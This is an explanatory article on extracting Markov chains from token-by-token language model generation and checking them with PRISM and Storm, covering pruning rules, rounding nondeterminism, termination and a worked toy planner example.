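# Probabilistic model checking of autoregressive language models: extracting Markov chains from token-by-token generation

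## What question does probabilistic model checking put to a language model?

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to do some specified thing. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, and writes the behaviour of interest as a logical formula. A program then calculates the probability of that behaviour. Communication protocols and unreliable hardware are typical subjects. Since 2025, a few research groups have applied the technique to language models, which also behave randomly. One prompt can lead to a vast number of different texts, each with some probability. The researchers want to know the total probability of texts with a particular property, such as answers that help with a crime or strings that don't describe a possible molecule.

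### From scores to text

A language model handles text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and each model has a fixed, finite vocabulary of them. A vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, according to *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026), but it can be much smaller. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) studies a model for planning manufacturing steps that has only 53. One special token marks the end of a response.

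The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. One run of the network on a prefix, called a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The decoding procedure picks one token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer prefix. An autoregressive model generates a sequence in this way, with each token conditioned on all the tokens before it. Generation stops at the end token or at a length limit. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a verification tool of the same name, treats a text that hits the limit as a complete response.

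The network's raw output is not yet a set of probabilities. It is a score z for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1. T is the temperature, a positive number set by whoever runs the model. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), so halving the temperature squares that ratio and widens the gap between a more likely token and a less likely one. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together. At T = 1, the scores enter the formula unchanged. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) ran the experiments in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* at this temperature, Wadhwa and colleagues define their probabilities at it, and Spieker and colleagues use it unless they state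 otherwise.

Because the exponential of a finite score is never zero, a decoder that draws from the full distribution gives every token some chance of coming next, and so every text some chance of appearing. A model could therefore nearly always produce a harmful text, so it is more useful to ask how probable such texts are than whether they are possible.

The probability of a whole text x, made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

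p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Every factor is also conditional on the prompt. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which is exact and does not assume that tokens are independent of one another. For example, suppose a model is given "The exam was", a prompt from the experiments of Gross and colleagues. With invented numbers, it gives "very" a probability of 0.2 as the next token, and after "The exam was very" it gives "hard" a probability of 0.3. The probability that it continues the prompt with "very hard" is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Each further token multiplies the probability by at most 1, so a long text usually has a tiny probability on its own, and the interesting quantities are total probabilities over large sets of texts.

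The text a model generates depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt yields the same text, except when ties or numerical noise change the choice. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs can differ. Greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches zero. It does not always find the most probable text, because a highly probable first token can lead to a series of improbable ones.

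Under greedy decoding, only one output is possible for a given prompt, so the probability that the output has a given property is either 0 or 1. Under sampling, the probability can lie anywhere in between and can change with the temperature. A claim that a model produces insecure code with some probability is therefore incomplete without the prompt and the decoding settings.

### The Markov chain and the formula

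A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) is the simplest mathematical model of a process that moves by chance in separate steps. The textbook chapter by Haddad and Moreaux (2008), *Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives its defining feature: the next state depends only on the current state, with probabilities that do not change over time. Formally a DTMC is a tuple (S, s₀, P, L):

- S is a finite set of states, and s₀ is the state in which every run begins.
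- P gives the probability P(s, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ in one step. For each s these probabilities sum to 1.
- L assigns to each state the labels that are true there, such as "valid" or "harm".

In the Markov chain for a language model, each state is a prefix, which can serve as a state because it contains the entire text so far. Each transition appends one token and has the probability that the softmax gives to that token. A finished text is an absorbing state, meaning that it leads back to itself with probability 1, so a run that enters it never leaves. The complete chain for a large model would be far too big to write down, so in practice researchers leave out improbable continuations.

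Much of the model-checking literature concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which some moves are random and others are chosen by a player, a controller or an adversary. The analysis of an MDP has to cover every way of making those choices, and it typically yields a best or worst case. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a DTMC as an MDP with one choice per state. Text generation fits that simpler case once the prompt, the network's parameters and the decoding rule are fixed, because any remaining variation is random.

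The formulas come from probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. Its central operator, P, refers to the probability of an event along a run. (This P is not the transition function above.) The operator contains a temporal symbol and a condition on states. F means "eventually", so F harm is true of a run that at some point enters a state labeled "harm". G means "globally", so G clean is true of a run if every state on it is labeled "clean".

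In the notation of *The P operator*, a page in the manual for the model checker PRISM, `P=?[F harm]` returns the probability that a run from the initial state ever reaches a state labelled "harm". This is the reachability probability, and most of the work on language models concerns it. `P=?[G clean]` returns the probability that every state in the run is labelled "clean". A run fails that test exactly when it reaches a state without the label, so the result is 1 minus the probability of reaching such a state, and an algorithm for F also works for G.

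The threshold form, `P>=0.9[F valid]`, is true if a run reaches a valid state with probability at least 0.9, and false otherwise. Strictly, only this form belongs to PCTL, whose formulas are true or false of a state; PRISM adds the form with a question mark as a convenience. A threshold suits a decision about whether to accept a system, but the probability returned by the question-mark form is more informative because it also shows how far the system is from the threshold. PRISM also allows a limit on the number of steps, so `P=?[F<=20 harm]` gives the probability of reaching a harmful state within 20 transitions, which is 20 tokens if each transition appends one token.

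### What PRISM and Storm do with them

Researchers have used two model checkers on language models, PRISM and Storm. Each takes a chain and a formula as input. The user can describe the chain in a modelling language, most commonly the PRISM language, which both tools accept. The program then builds the full set of states and the table of transition probabilities. A user who already has the states and transitions can supply them directly instead.

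For a query such as `P=?[F harm]`, the program calculates a value x(s) for every state: the probability of reaching the label from there. The value is 1 for a state that has the label and 0 for a state from which no path leads to it. For every other state it is an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over all next states s′

The answer to the query is x(s₀). If the chain contains cycles, these equations depend on one another, and tools often approximate the solution iteratively. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) caution in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that the standard version of this procedure is, strictly speaking, unsound, and Storm offers exact arithmetic for users who need it. In a chain for text generation, each step lengthens the text, so no run returns to an earlier prefix. Spieker and colleagues point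 out that a single pass from the end states back to the start therefore computes every value without iterative error. The program computes the result over all paths in the chain at once, without simulating any runs.

In the somewhat simplified account of Hensel and colleagues, a model checker given a threshold formula either reports that the property holds, reports that it fails, or runs out of time or memory. Running out is a constant risk with language models, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. If the program has no errors, any result it reports is guaranteed to be correct for the chain it received, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether that chain accurately represents the language model.

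The studies are more alike in the quantity they calculate than in the software they use. Gross and colleagues write their chains in the PRISM language and check them with Storm, while Spieker and colleagues use PRISM throughout. Kapoor and colleagues frame their method in terms of DTMCs and PCTL, but when the property concerns only finished texts, they add up the probabilities of the harmful end states, which is the same calculation as model checking for this kind of formula. Wadhwa and colleagues compute bounds directly from a tree of the continuations that their program has explored.

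### The quantity

Wadhwa and colleagues define that quantity as a sum over all complete responses s to a prompt:

P = Σ p(s) · 1[s has property X]

The bracketed term is 1 for a response with property X and 0 for any other, so the sum is the total probability that the model gives to responses with that property, for this prompt and this way of decoding. A procedure called an oracle decides which responses have the property. It may be anything from a search for a forbidden string to a second language model acting as judge. Kapoor and colleagues use a sum of the same kind for harmful continuations up to a fixed length, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) poses the problem in nearly the same terms.

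The sum measures how often X would occur if the model answered the same prompt over and over. It covers answers that nobody has yet seen, whereas inspecting one output shows only whether that output has X.

Two models may both refuse a dangerous request under greedy decoding, and so look equally safe, even though one assigns far more probability than the other to texts in which it complies. Kapoor and colleagues built their method to detect this difference. To add up the probabilities of such texts, or even some of them, a researcher needs the model's next-token probabilities and not just its text. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore have in mind people who work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and developers who want to evaluate their closed models internally before release.

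### How the approach developed

PCTL is much older than large language models. Haddad and Moreaux trace the first attempt to verify temporal formulas on discrete-time chains to 1985, and Hansson and Jonsson published PCTL in 1994, with algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the chain and the formula. PRISM became one of the main tools, and another tool, Storm, became open source in 2017. Researchers first applied these methods to neural networks used as controllers. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reduces the behaviour of a network-controlled system to an MDP that a model checker can handle, and *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to controllers that themselves act at random. *COOL-MC* (2022), by Gross, Jansen and colleagues, connected Storm to a standard training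 environment so that users could check learned policies, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) continues that work. In this research the network is typically a policy acting in an uncertain environment, whereas in text generation the randomness comes from the network's own output distribution. In September 2025 Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb presented LLMChecker, to their knowledge the first use of PCTL model checking on the text generation of a large language model. BEAVER followed in December 2025 and computes upper and lower bounds on the probability instead of a single figure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (July 2026) derives a lower bound on the probability of harmful output, and in September 2026 Spieker and colleagues published a pipeline that attaches a certified interval to each result from PRISM. In October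 2026 Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and took their rule for discarding improbable tokens from LLMChecker.

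## In what sense is token-by-token generation a Markov chain?

The states of the Markov chain are whole prefixes. The next step therefore depends only on the current state, as a Markov chain requires, even though one word near the start of a prompt can change what a language model writes a thousand tokens later.

### The prefix as the state

A chain that kept only the latest token would lose information. "The exam was very" and "The soup was very" both end in "very", so the chain would have to give "hard" the same probability after each. A longer memory only reduces the problem. *Additive Multi-Step Markov Chains and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Usatenko, Melnyk and Pritula, 2026) defines an N-order Markov chain as one in which the next symbol depends only on the N symbols before it. Such a chain still ignores anything earlier, and its number of parameters grows exponentially with N.

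Token-by-token generation is a Markov chain when each state is the full prefix. A run can reach a given prefix only by adding its tokens in order, so the current state already determines all the earlier ones. The chain takes its transition probabilities from the network, so the probability of a path is the chain-rule product for the text. The chain therefore assigns the same probability as the model to every token sequence, and the same total to any set of sequences.

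A DTMC also needs transition probabilities that stay the same over time. A chain whose states are prefixes meets this condition even if the decoder treats the tenth token differently from the first, because the length of the prefix gives the position.

The drawback is the number of states. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows up to |V|^L sequences of length L. The manufacturing model that Spieker and colleagues studied has a tiny vocabulary of 53 tokens, and they follow its outputs to a depth of at most 20. That still allows up to 53²⁰ sequences, or about 3 × 10³⁴, though the true number is somewhat lower because a sequence stops growing at the end token. Computing all the transitions would take one forward pass for each shorter prefix, about 6 × 10³² in total. At a billion passes per second, this would take more than a million times the age of the universe.

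In many other applications of model checking, different paths lead to the same state, so the model checker can reuse the value it calculated there. The full chain does not allow this because two different prefixes never become the same prefix later. Merging prefixes would make the chain smaller, but the result is exact only if the merged prefixes have the same future as far as the property is concerned.

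### A chain over context windows

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, build a different chain, which stays finite even if generation never stops. Its states are all sequences of 1 to K tokens, where K is the maximum number of tokens the network accepts as input (its context window). While a sequence is shorter than K, each step appends a token, as in the prefix tree. Once the window is full, each step also deletes the oldest token.

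Zekri and colleagues give a small example with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. This gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The chain moves from 10 to 100 or 101. It moves from 101 to 010 or 011, because the leading 1 drops out. Each row of the 14 × 14 transition matrix has just two non-zero entries, one for each possible next token. They trained a small GPT-like network on a string of 40 binary digits and filled in the matrix by prompting the network with every possible state. They estimate that the matrix for GPT-3 would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries.

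They prove that this chain eventually settles into a long-run pattern. The softmax gives every token some probability, so any full window can turn into any other in exactly K steps, as new tokens replace all the old ones. A window made of K copies of one token can also follow itself, which rules out a fixed cycle. It follows that the chain has a unique stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities over windows that a further step leaves unchanged. The chain approaches this distribution from every prompt. After n steps, the probability of being in any particular state differs from its stationary value by at most

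(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. A higher temperature raises ε and speeds up convergence. In the small example, the chain needed about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, and at 0.2 it had still not converged after a million.

For a large model, the bound is too weak to be informative. If the vocabulary has T tokens, there are T^K full windows whose probabilities sum to 1, so ε can be at most 1/T^K. For GPT-3 that is below 10⁻⁹⁶⁰⁰, and the bound stays close to 1 for any text anyone could generate. Zekri and colleagues plot the bound for three large models, but they set ε to 10⁻⁶, far above this maximum. A real model may converge much faster than the bound requires, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

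They also think that reaching the stationary distribution should send the model into a deterministic loop, which they connect to the well-known fault of endless repetition. The proof doesn't show this, because every full window has a positive stationary probability and the chain keeps moving among them. The output would look like a loop if repetitive windows held most of the probability, but whether they do depends on the model.

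The window chain is suited to long-run questions, such as how often a phrase appears in endless output, but not to most safety questions. Since the chain can get from any full window to any other, it will visit all of them with probability 1 if it runs forever. The query `P=?[F harm]` would therefore return 1 for every prompt if at least one full window counts as harmful. The end token doesn't prevent this, because in this construction it is an ordinary token with more text after it. In the prefix tree, by contrast, a run starts from one prompt, visits each prefix at most once and stops at the end token. The probability of harm before that point depends on the prompt and can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

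### What has to stay fixed

The transition probabilities are well defined only if the next-token distribution is determined by the prefix and fixed settings, including the network's weights and the temperature. The starting prefix must contain the full prompt, along with any system instructions and formatting tokens that the user doesn't see. Spieker and colleagues note that any fixed temperature gives a valid distribution at each step and so a valid DTMC.

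Many decoders also discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two, with rescaled probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three, with 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. Either rule needs only the distribution at the current prefix, so the process is still a Markov chain on prefixes. But the discarded tokens and every text that continues from them have probability zero, so a probability calculated from the full distribution can be wrong for a product that uses top-p.

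Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The prefix lists those tokens, so a state that contains the whole prefix needs no extra memory. A state that contains only the context window would be insufficient if the penalty also counted tokens that had dropped out of the window.

Some influences on the next token lie outside the prefix. For example, an operator might switch some requests to a newer version of the model, and the researcher then has to analyse each version separately or add the version to the state. In a conversation, the user's later messages enter the prefix but aren't sampled from the softmax, so the chain has no probabilities for them unless the researcher supplies some.

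Beam search doesn't fit a Markov chain whose states are single partial texts. It keeps several partial texts at once, extends each of them, and retains the extensions with the highest total probability. Say the beam holds two texts, A (probability 0.5) and B (0.4). A has ten equally likely next tokens, so each extension has a total probability of 0.05. B has two, so each extension has 0.2. Beam search keeps both extensions of B and drops A. If B also had ten equally likely next tokens, each of its extensions would have 0.04, and beam search would keep two extensions of A instead. What happens to A depends on B, so A alone doesn't determine the transition probabilities. One could define the state as the whole set of partial texts, but the usual form of beam search involves no random draws, so the resulting chain would follow a single path.

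### Rounding and the word "exact"

Even with all the settings fixed, the same prefix may not produce the same probabilities twice. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for language models. Just above 1, the numbers BF16 can represent are about 0.008 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to the next of these numbers. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each result rounds back to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

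The order of addition can change because servers process many requests together in a batch. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks. A user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. A post from the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies this varying load as the main reason that nearly all public services are nondeterministic, and rejects the common explanation that results vary with which processor core finishes first. *CoRun* (2026), which proposes a scheduling method for deterministic output, also names changing batches as a major source of nondeterminism.

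Hardware and batch size can have a large effect on the generated text, even under greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues ran models with 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of maths problems, over 90% of the examples diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. In one case, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run, almost six percentage points higher than "have". In another run, "know" had a probability of 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model chose "have".

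*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities directly, repeating each configuration 50 times in BF16 with models that fit on a single processor. Probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The scores before the softmax varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, so the pattern comes from the softmax. A small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, so the two studies don't support a simple rule about batch size.

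Rounding can still matter for rare texts, because the *relative* change in p is about (1 − p)δ, which doesn't vanish when p is small. If a token has a probability of 0.001 and its score rises by 0.05 (an invented figure), its probability rises by about 5%. If the scores of 20 such tokens along a path all rose by this amount, the path's probability would be multiplied by about 2.7. Errors in different directions would partly cancel. The absolute change is tiny in either case, but the ratio matters to someone who wants to know whether a harmful output occurs once in a million runs or once in three million.

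This limits what "exact" can mean. A program that evaluates each prefix once and stores the probabilities produces one chain, for which a model checker can calculate an exact answer. A busy server doesn't implement a single chain, because its probabilities also depend on other people's requests. Even on a private machine, the extracted chain may not match the deployed model, since the extraction program can evaluate hundreds of prefixes in one batch while the deployed model handles one at a time. The certified interval of Spieker and colleagues covers the probability of paths that the extraction left out. It doesn't cover rounding differences on the paths that were kept, because their proof assumes that the chain and the model assign identical probabilities there.

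Researchers can reduce the variation by using more time or memory. FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues, whose own method stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. With their method, fewer than 3.4% of examples diverged. Software can also add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *LLM-42* (2026), this works, but a single request for deterministic output cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%. A correction for differences between number formats, proposed in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), adds less than 4% to the running time for small batches but doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Speed matters less for model checking than for a public service because extraction can run offline, so the slower arithmetic would make sense there. Strictly, though, the answer would then apply only to a deployment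 that uses the same arithmetic.

### Generation that never ends

The "eventually" in a reachability query raises the question of whether a run ever finishes. A language model is *tight* if generation reaches the end token with probability 1. A model can give the end token a positive probability at every step and still fail this test. Suppose the probability of stopping is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The probability of never stopping is

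(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · (1 − 1/16) · … = 1/2

so half of all runs go on forever. The chance of stopping shrinks too fast.

To prevent this, it is enough that the end token always has a probability of at least δ > 0, because the probability of still running after n steps is then at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which goes to 0. Zekri and colleagues prove such a minimum as part of an argument about training data. Under their assumptions about the network, each token has a probability of at least 1 / (T · exp(2B/τ)), where T is the vocabulary size, τ is the temperature, and B is a limit on the total size of the weights in the output layer. This minimum doesn't depend on the length of the text, so it implies that such a model is tight under ordinary sampling. It has little practical use, because B adds up the weights for the whole vocabulary, which makes the minimum so small that the guarantee would allow astronomically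 long outputs.

Truncation can remove even that guarantee. If a model starts to repeat a phrase and the end token is never among the k most likely tokens during the repetition, top-k sampling can't stop. Greedy decoding can fail to stop for the same reason.

Endless runs also affect the two kinds of query differently. A run that produces harmless text forever satisfies `G clean`, since no state violates the condition, but fails `F valid` if only a finished text can be valid. In practice, researchers impose a length limit, which ensures that every run ends and turns "eventually" into "within L tokens". They must then decide how to count a text cut off by the limit. Wadhwa and colleagues accept it as a complete response, whereas Spieker and colleagues record it as a separate outcome.

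### Several token sequences for one text

Each path through the chain is a sequence of tokens, but people usually ask about text, and several sequences can spell the same text. A vocabulary might contain "hard" as one token and also "h", "ha", "ard" and "rd". A tokeniser, the program that converts text into tokens, normally picks one of the possible splits, but a model that samples its output can produce any of them. If every string of letters within "hard" were a token, the word could be split in eight ways, because each of the three gaps between letters may or may not be a boundary.

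The probability of a text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the token paths that spell it. Suppose the single token "hard" has probability 0.3, while "h" has probability 0.002 and "ard" follows it with probability 0.5. The two paths together give 0.3 + 0.001 = 0.301. The difference is trivial here, but longer texts have more paths, and following only the tokeniser's preferred path gives only a lower bound on the probability.

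Different tokenizations of the same text also have to remain separate states. The network receives tokens, so "h" followed by "ard" is a different input from "hard" and may lead to a different distribution for the next token. A chain whose states were plain strings would merge the two and could lose information that affects the next token. It is safer to keep the token prefixes as states and compute the label from the text they spell, so that a query for a forbidden word counts every tokenization of it.

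## How is a finite chain extracted from a model?

The full prefix tree is too big to build, so an extraction program builds only its more probable part. It starts from the prompt and repeats a short loop:

1. Run the network on a prefix to get the probability of every possible next token.
2. Keep some of the most probable tokens and create a new state for each of the longer prefixes they produce.
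3. Send the remaining probability to a sink state, an absorbing state that stands for all the continuations the program will not follow.
4. Do the same for every new prefix that has neither ended nor reached a depth limit.

The program then writes the states and transitions to a file for the model checker. It can calculate how much probability it discards at each prefix, but it does not explore the continuations of the discarded tokens.

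Pruning is practical because language models often concentrate their probability on a few tokens. Gross and colleagues measured this on 153 prompts from a public collection. In Google's Gemma models, the three most probable tokens together had more than 90% of the probability on average, while Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same total. A pruning rule must also work at positions where hundreds of tokens are plausible, which an average can hide.

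### The α-k rule

LLMChecker, the tool built by Gross and colleagues, sorts the next tokens by probability and keeps them from the top down until their sum reaches a threshold α. It never keeps more than k. Kapoor and colleagues, who adopted the rule, write the number of tokens kept at a prefix s as

m(s) = min(j(s), k)

where j(s) is the smallest number of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least α. Take α = 0.9 and k = 3. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.92, the program keeps only that one. If the top three have 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1, it keeps all three. If they have 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, it stops at three because of k, and 0.55 goes to the sink.

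The published algorithm is a function that calls itself. Its inputs include a string, the parent state, the probability of the transition from that parent, and the number of steps left. It works as follows:

- It creates a state for the string and a transition from the parent to that state.
- It stops there if no steps are left, or if the string is a special placeholder.
- Otherwise it runs the network and calls itself for each token it keeps, with one step fewer, while adding up the probabilities of those tokens.
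- It calls itself once more with the placeholder as the string and 1 minus that sum as the probability.

The placeholder state is LLMChecker's sink, and each expanded prefix has its own. The algorithm does not check for the end token, so it would keep adding tokens after the model had finished its response. This hardly matters for four-token continuations of "The exam was", but an analysis of complete answers needs that check.

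The algorithm follows one branch to its end before starting the next. Kapoor and colleagues instead expand all prefixes of the same length together, which suits a graphics processor better. Both orders produce the same chain, because the choice of tokens at one prefix doesn't depend on any other branch.

If every prefix keeps k tokens, the tree has k^L leaves at depth L. Gross and colleagues varied α and k for the smaller Gemma model. With k = 9 and α = 1, so that only k limited the branching, the chain had 911 states. Lowering α to 0.9 reduced it to 499, and then raising k to 32,000 increased it to 9,637. The computed probability of text with a male bias was 0.004, 0.004 and 0.005 respectively. Gross and colleagues list a depth of 2 for all three runs, but a tree of depth 2 with k = 9 would have 101 states, while a tree of depth 3 would have 911, made up of 1 + 9 + 81 + 729 prefixes and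 1 + 9 + 81 placeholders.

The choice of model affects the chain's size even more than the settings do. For the prompt "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5, the chain had 11 states for BERT, 94 for the larger Gemma model, about 17,000 for the smaller one and more than 255,000 for Mistral-7B. BERT's 11 states (six prefixes along a single path, plus five placeholders) are the fewest possible at this depth, so one token must have reached the threshold on its own at every step. A small chain doesn't imply good output, since Gross and colleagues say that BERT and the larger Gemma model produced nothing useful for this prompt.

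Kapoor and colleagues point out that the rule guarantees a minimum explored probability as long as k never cuts the selection short. Each step then keeps at least α of the probability, so paths of length L keep at least α^L in total. This minimum falls quickly with length. For α = 0.8 and L = 5, it is about 0.33, so up to about two thirds of the probability could go to placeholders. If k does cut the selection short, the explored share can be even smaller.

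### Thresholds for tokens and for paths

Spieker and colleagues keep every token whose probability is at least τ (0.5% by default) and send the remaining probability to an absorbing state called LOW_PROB. The program also sends a path to LOW_PROB if the product of the probabilities along it falls below a floor ρ (10⁻⁴ by default). A path that reaches 20 tokens without ending goes to another absorbing state, TRUNCATED.

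Both thresholds are necessary because τ applies to the probability of a single token and ρ to the probability of the whole path. A token with a probability of 0.02 passes τ, but three such tokens in a row give a path probability of 0.000008, which is below ρ. A token with a probability of 0.004 immediately after the prompt fails τ, even though its path probability is 40 times ρ.

The floor ρ also limits the size of the tree. Two prefixes of the same length can't both occur in one run, so the probabilities of all prefixes of that length sum to at most 1. At most 10,000 of them can therefore have a probability of 10⁻⁴ or more. Over 20 levels, the program needs fewer than 200,000 forward passes, regardless of vocabulary size. The α-k rule has no such floor, and with k = 15 it would allow more than 10²³ leaves at the same depth.

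The chains that Spieker and colleagues extracted were much smaller than this limit. For the manufacturing planner, they averaged 934 states when the model was trained on 1% of the data, and 16 to 18 when it was trained on 10% or more. For a model that generates molecules as strings of text, with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, the chains averaged 13,150 states, and the largest had 37,397.

The weakness of τ is that it does not guarantee a minimum share of explored probability. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, each token's probability is 0.001, which is below the default threshold. All the probability at that prefix then goes to LOW_PROB, whereas the α-k rule would still follow k of the tokens.

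The last two absorbing outcomes are INVALID and SUCCESS. The program checks each prefix against a grammar and sends violations to INVALID. For the manufacturing model, violations include a padding token before the end of the plan and a marker that closes an empty chain of operations. A text that ends properly goes to SUCCESS, which means only that it is complete and well formed. A separate label records whether it also meets the requirement under study.

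Every path ends in one of the four outcomes, so their probabilities must sum to 1. Spieker and colleagues used this to check their program, and the sum differed from 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁰ in all 37,554 chains. Since the chain accounts for all the probability, the amount in the sinks also limits how far the model's true probability can be from the computed one.

### A toy planner

A small invented planner shows the effect of both rules. It writes P for a primary step, which gives a part its shape, F for a finishing step, and E for the end of the plan. Its next-token probabilities are:

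| Prefix | P | F | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| P | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| PF | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| FP | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

A plan is *ordered* if it has exactly one P, at the beginning, followed by any number of Fs and then E. For example, PE and PFE are ordered, while FE and FPE are misordered.

This example uses τ = 0.05, a depth limit of 3, and the default ρ, which is too low to matter here. At the start, the program keeps P and F and sends E's 0.02 to LOW_PROB. After P, it keeps F and E. The plan PE is complete, with probability 0.90 × 0.27 = 0.243, while the unfinished prefix PF has probability 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. After PF, only E passes the threshold, which gives PFE a probability of 0.63 × 0.95 = 0.5985. The two ordered plans have a total probability of 0.8415.

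On the other branch, the prefix F has a probability of 0.08. It leads to FE with 0.08 × 0.36 = 0.0288 and to FP with 0.08 × 0.60 = 0.048. From FP, the program keeps E, which gives FPE a probability of 0.0432, and F, which gives the unfinished prefix FPF a probability of 0.00336. FPF has reached the depth limit, so its probability goes to TRUNCATED. The misordered plans together have 0.0720. LOW_PROB collects the discarded tokens from all five expanded prefixes:

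0.02 + 0.027 + 0.0032 + 0.0315 + 0.00144 = 0.08314

The α-k rule, with α = 0.9, k = 2 and an added test for the end token, gives a different chain. At the start, the probability of P alone reaches 0.90, so the program discards F, and the chain contains no plan that begins with F. After P it keeps F and E, and after PF it keeps only E.

| | τ = 0.05, depth 3 | α = 0.9, k = 2, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
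| Ordered plans (PE, PFE) | 0.8415 | 0.8415 |
| Misordered plans (FE, FPE) | 0.0720 | 0 |
| Discarded tokens | 0.08314 | 0.1585 |
| Cut off at the depth limit | 0.00336 | 0 |
| Forward passes | 5 | 3 |

Both chains contain the same ordered plans, but a query for misordered plans returns 0.0720 on one chain and 0 on the other. The result is 0 because P alone narrowly reaches α at the first step. If P had a probability of 0.89 and F 0.09 at that step, the program would keep F too, and the computed probability of a misordered plan would rise from 0 to 0.081.

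The τ rule also discards some sequences that are more probable than ones it keeps. It drops PP, which has a probability of 0.027, but keeps FPF, which has 0.00336, because the threshold applies to each token's probability at the current step. BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues) avoids this by keeping every possible next token as an unexplored leaf and always expanding the most probable leaf. The τ rule even discards the empty plan, E on its own, although it is already complete and the program could have labelled it without another forward pass.

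### What rescaling would change

Neither rule rescales the probabilities it keeps. A program could instead drop the sink and divide the kept probabilities at each prefix by their sum, so they add up to 1. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, does this after making the same cut as α. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes several related methods, including ε-sampling, which keeps tokens above a fixed probability, much like τ.

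In the toy planner, rescaling the τ chain would raise the probability of an ordered plan from 0.8415 to 0.9184 and that of a misordered plan from 0.0720 to 0.0780. The α-k chain keeps only ordered plans, so rescaling it would raise their probability to exactly 1, although the planner writes FE or FPE in 7.2% of runs.

The distortion grows with the length of the text, because rescaling divides a path's probability by the share of probability kept at each step. If each step keeps 95%, a 20-token text would appear about 2.8 times (1/0.95²⁰) as likely as it is.

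Gross and colleagues considered normalising the probabilities but decided against it, to keep a direct connection to how the language model works. Spieker and colleagues must leave the probabilities unnormalised because their proof requires each path in the chain to have the same probability as in the model. Normalising would be right if the deployed system discarded the same tokens and normalised the probabilities of the rest. The normalised chain would then describe the system people use, omitting only what lies beyond the depth limit.

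### Writing the chain for PRISM

The sink also makes the probabilities at each prefix sum to 1. A PRISM model consists of commands, each with a condition on the current state followed by the possible moves and their probabilities. According to the *Commands* page of the PRISM manual, the program flags a command if its probabilities don't sum to 1. Without a sink or rescaling, the extracted chain would break this rule at nearly every prefix.

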